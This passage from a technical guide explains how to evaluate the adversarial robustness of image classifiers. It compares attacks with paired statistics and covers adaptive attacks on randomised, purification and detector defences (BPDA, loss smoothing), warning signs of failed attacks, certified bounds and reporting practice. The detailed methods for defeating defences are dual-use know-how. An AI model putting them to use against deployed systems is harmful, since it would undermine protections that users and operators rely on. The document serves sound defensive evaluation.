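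But the attacks used the same images, and their results differed on only 74 of them. ACG alone broke 68 of these, and APGD alone broke the other six. If each of the 74 had been equally likely to be broken by either attack, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 2 in $10^{14}$.

Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first attack breaks and $c$ the number that only the second breaks. The first attack's lead is $b - c$, and if the attacks are equally strong, its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}$. A lead of 30 images is therefore more than two standard errors only if $b + c$ is less than 225. Evaluators should publish $b$ and $c$, or the result for every image, as well as the two totals.

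The same formula applies to two defences under the same attacks, but they usually disagree on far more images. RST and a 2021 model by Sehwag and colleagues are a close case:

| Defence | Accuracy after APGD, five runs | Accuracy after ACG, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| RST | 60.41% | 59.97% |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | 60.42% | 59.82% |

RST is one image behind the other classifier under APGD and 15 images ahead under ACG. If the two classifiers disagreed on 1,000 images, a made-up but plausible number, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 32 images. Neither ranking would then be reliable, and a leaderboard should treat the two as tied.

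A stronger attack can also reverse a lead that passes this test, as PGD-ODI did when it put RST ahead of UAT. The standard error reflects uncertainty from the choice of test images, but not from adversarial examples that the attacks failed to find.

### Raise the budget until accuracy stops falling

The evaluator should increase the number of steps and the number of restarts separately, because a run that is too short can fail from every starting point. The original test of ensemble diversity used ten PGD steps and left the 48% accuracy shown in the table above, but PGD with 100 steps reduced accuracy to zero.

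A simple rule is to keep doubling the budget until a doubling lowers accuracy by less than a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 0.1 points. However, a flat curve only shows that more of the same attack is unlikely to help. On MMA, APGD's success rate almost levelled off early in the run, while ACG's was still rising at the end and finished six points higher.

*Adversarial Frontiers* includes two more examples, both networks from Mądry's laboratory. Its combined attack, which searches for the smallest successful change to each image, had three query budgets:

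| Network | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet | 33.7% | 33.6% | 33.1% | 32.2% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped falling half a point above AutoAttack's result. On ImageNet, it seemed to have stopped after 8,000 queries, then fell by another half a point. AutoAttack used fewer queries on average, about 5,100 on CIFAR-10 and 3,200 on ImageNet, though it had the advantage of searching only for this one limit. When one attack stops lowering accuracy, the evaluator should therefore try a different one before ending the test.

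A tester can also stop restarting too early for individual images. If an image survives 20 independent ODI restarts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another restart would break it is still about 14%.

### Defences that need their own attack

ODI and ACG assume that gradients are informative, that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, and that any wrong label is a success. Some defences violate these assumptions, and adding restarts does not fix that. Against such defences, the evaluator needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence.

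Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Almost all of the papers that proposed these defences had already tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, whereas an ordinary network typically passes on every positive value. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the largest, so the logits jump and the gradient at one point is a poor guide even to nearby points.

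Neither ODI nor ACG would fix this. ODI would follow the gradient of a weighted sum of the same jumpy logits. ACG would calculate $\beta$ from the change between two gradients, and here that change would be mostly noise.

Smoothing the loss works. At each step, the attacker makes many copies of the current image, adds different random noise to each and follows the average gradient. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attack by Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps with 1,000 samples each and had a 100% success rate. The version by Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 samples and left the defence with 9% accuracy, while the two versions of APGD left it with 35% and 28%. The idea is simple, but a tester has to understand the defence to know that smoothing is the right attack.

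#### Randomised defences

Some defences change the input at random before classifying it. The usual adaptive attack averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. Gao and colleagues found that this averaging is often unnecessary. They attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on every image, whether it took ten steps with five draws each or 50 steps with one draw each.

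They then retested five published defences without averaging. After they adjusted the number and size of the steps, success rates were between 96.1% and 100%. They say this worked because many small steps already average out a limited amount of randomness. They still recommend explicit averaging for more strongly randomised defences.

Randomness in a defence also changes how to count the attack's successes. Suppose a classifier mislabels an image 5% of the time by chance. Over 20 attempts, it has a 64% chance of making at least one error, even if the attack does nothing. Counting a single error as a successful attack would then be unfair to the defence. A better test takes a majority vote over repeated predictions, using fresh random draws after the attack has finished.

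#### Purification and detectors

Purification tries to clean an input before the classifier sees it. A recent form uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it. The attack has to include the cleaning step, because an adversarial example made for the bare classifier may not survive it. JPEG compression is a simple example. When Pintor and colleagues tested the full defence on adversarial examples made for the network without compression, accuracy was still 51% to 74%. An attack that took the compression into account reduced it to 1%.

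Compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker can run it normally on the forward pass and compute the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

A detector rejects inputs that look suspicious, so the attacker must cause a wrong label *and* avoid rejection. Deep neural rejection treats "reject" as an extra class. The ordinary margin loss would count that class as a wrong answer and could lead the attack straight into it. The attacker should leave it out:

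$$\max_{i \ne y,\ i \ne \text{reject}} z_i - z_y.$$

Even this isn't quite enough, because the chosen wrong class must also end up with a higher score than "reject".

#### A defence that failed three times

The MNIST defence with the impossible results shows how easily an adaptive test can go wrong. Carlini found that its test code used BPDA on a component where BPDA weakened the attack. Changing one line to remove BPDA reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

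The defence's inventors responded by adding a component that rounded values. This time the attack was missing BPDA where it was needed, and adding it again took one line of code. In May 2024 the inventors released a third version with much larger changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

BPDA weakened the attack on the first version but was essential against the second. No fixed procedure would have worked against both, which supports the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated.

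### Signs that an attack has failed

Evaluators can at least automate some of the checks. Pintor and colleagues propose six:

| Warning sign | How to detect it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average over random copies |
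| Lost success | The last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Keep the best point |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The attack fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Attack the full defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image freely | Change the loss |

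The evaluator runs the first two checks on a few images before the main attack, because a fault found by either would make the rest of the test useless. The next three checks come after the attack, and the last is for attacks that still fail for no apparent reason. An adversarial example must exist when there is no limit on how much the image can change, since the attacker could replace it with an image from another class.

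The last check is sensitive. It gave a warning on all six published defences that Pintor and colleagues tested with APGD, including RST and MMA, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. ACG's large gain on MMA supports their judgement of that defence. On RST, however, the best attack in the earlier comparison lowered accuracy only 0.74 points further than five APGD runs did. A search that gets stuck with no limit on the perturbation may have missed only adversarial examples far outside the ball. The warning is therefore a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't measure how wrong the score is.

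Pintor and colleagues stress that a test with no warnings doesn't prove a defence robust, because the checks cover only known faults.

### Bounds from below

Verification gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no allowed change can alter the label of a given image. If the margin is linear, with value $m$ at the original image and gradient $g$, its highest value in the epsilon-ball is

$$m + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

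If this is below zero, the image is safe from every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Real networks are not linear, so the proof needs more work. Take a tiny network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. Its margin is

$$\max(0,\ a+b) + \max(0,\ a-b) - 3.$$

A quick verifier bounds each part separately. Each maximum is at most 2, so the margin is at most 1, and the proof fails because this bound is above zero. But the two parts can't both reach 2 at the same time, since the first needs $b = 1$ and the second needs $b = -1$.

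An exact verifier checks all four combinations of the two parts being active or inactive. The margin is linear in each case, and its highest value across the four is −1, so the image is safe. With $n$ such parts there can be $2^n$ cases. Practical verifiers rule out many cases at once, but may still be unable to handle large networks.

The share of images that a verifier proves safe is the certified accuracy, and

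$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy after attack}.$$

Suppose attacks fail on 6,000 of 10,000 images and a verifier proves 5,700 of those safe. The attacks then missed adversarial examples on at most 300 images. If an exact verifier can decide whether each of those 300 is safe, it gives the exact number missed. Comparing attacks gives only a minimum. In the overlap table, for example, APGD missed at least 0.68% of images, because ACG broke them.

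If one defence's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy after attack on the same images, the first is more robust on those images, and no future attack can change that ranking. However, a certificate covers only the system and perturbation limit in the proof. Randomised smoothing, for example, certifies a classifier that votes over many noisy copies of the input, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the underlying network without the vote.

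### What to report

A robustness score is hard to interpret without the test behind it. For the average CIFAR-10 model in the overlap table, an adequate summary would be:

*Robust accuracy is at most 56.99% on 10,000 test images, for a white-box attacker with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. An image counts as broken if either APGD or ACG breaks it. Each attack used the margin loss and five runs of 100 steps, the first from the centre of the permitted region and the others from uniform starts.*

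The report should give each attack's result separately, the accuracy at each budget, and the number of forward and backward passes. For PGD-ODI, it should also give the number and size of the ODI steps, and whether the total number of passes includes them.

An attack's result can also depend on which software library implements it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from all the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They say that such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. An evaluator should therefore check the library on a model with a known result before using it, and report the library's name and version.

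The number of test images limits how finely a report can rank defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack at several limits on 1,024 images per model. At that sample size, a difference of 0.3 percentage points is about three images, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points. So 1,024 images are enough to reveal large differences in vulnerability, but not to rank closely matched defences.

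Average loss is useful for checking an attack but can't replace accuracy. Durgule compared small, adversarially trained classifiers of clothing pictures and found that models with very different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves. The step at which each image first became adversarial distinguished the models better.

A report should also say what kind of model the evidence covers. The published tests of PGD-ODI and ACG described so far all use image classifiers, mostly with an L-infinity limit. Pintor and colleagues also tried their warning signs on two malware detectors and a system that recognises spoken keywords, so the warning signs have somewhat broader support. PGD-ODI and ACG both rely on small, continuous changes to the input. Text consists of separate words or characters, so an attacker would have to adapt them to use them on text, and their success rates on images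 don't show how well they would work there.
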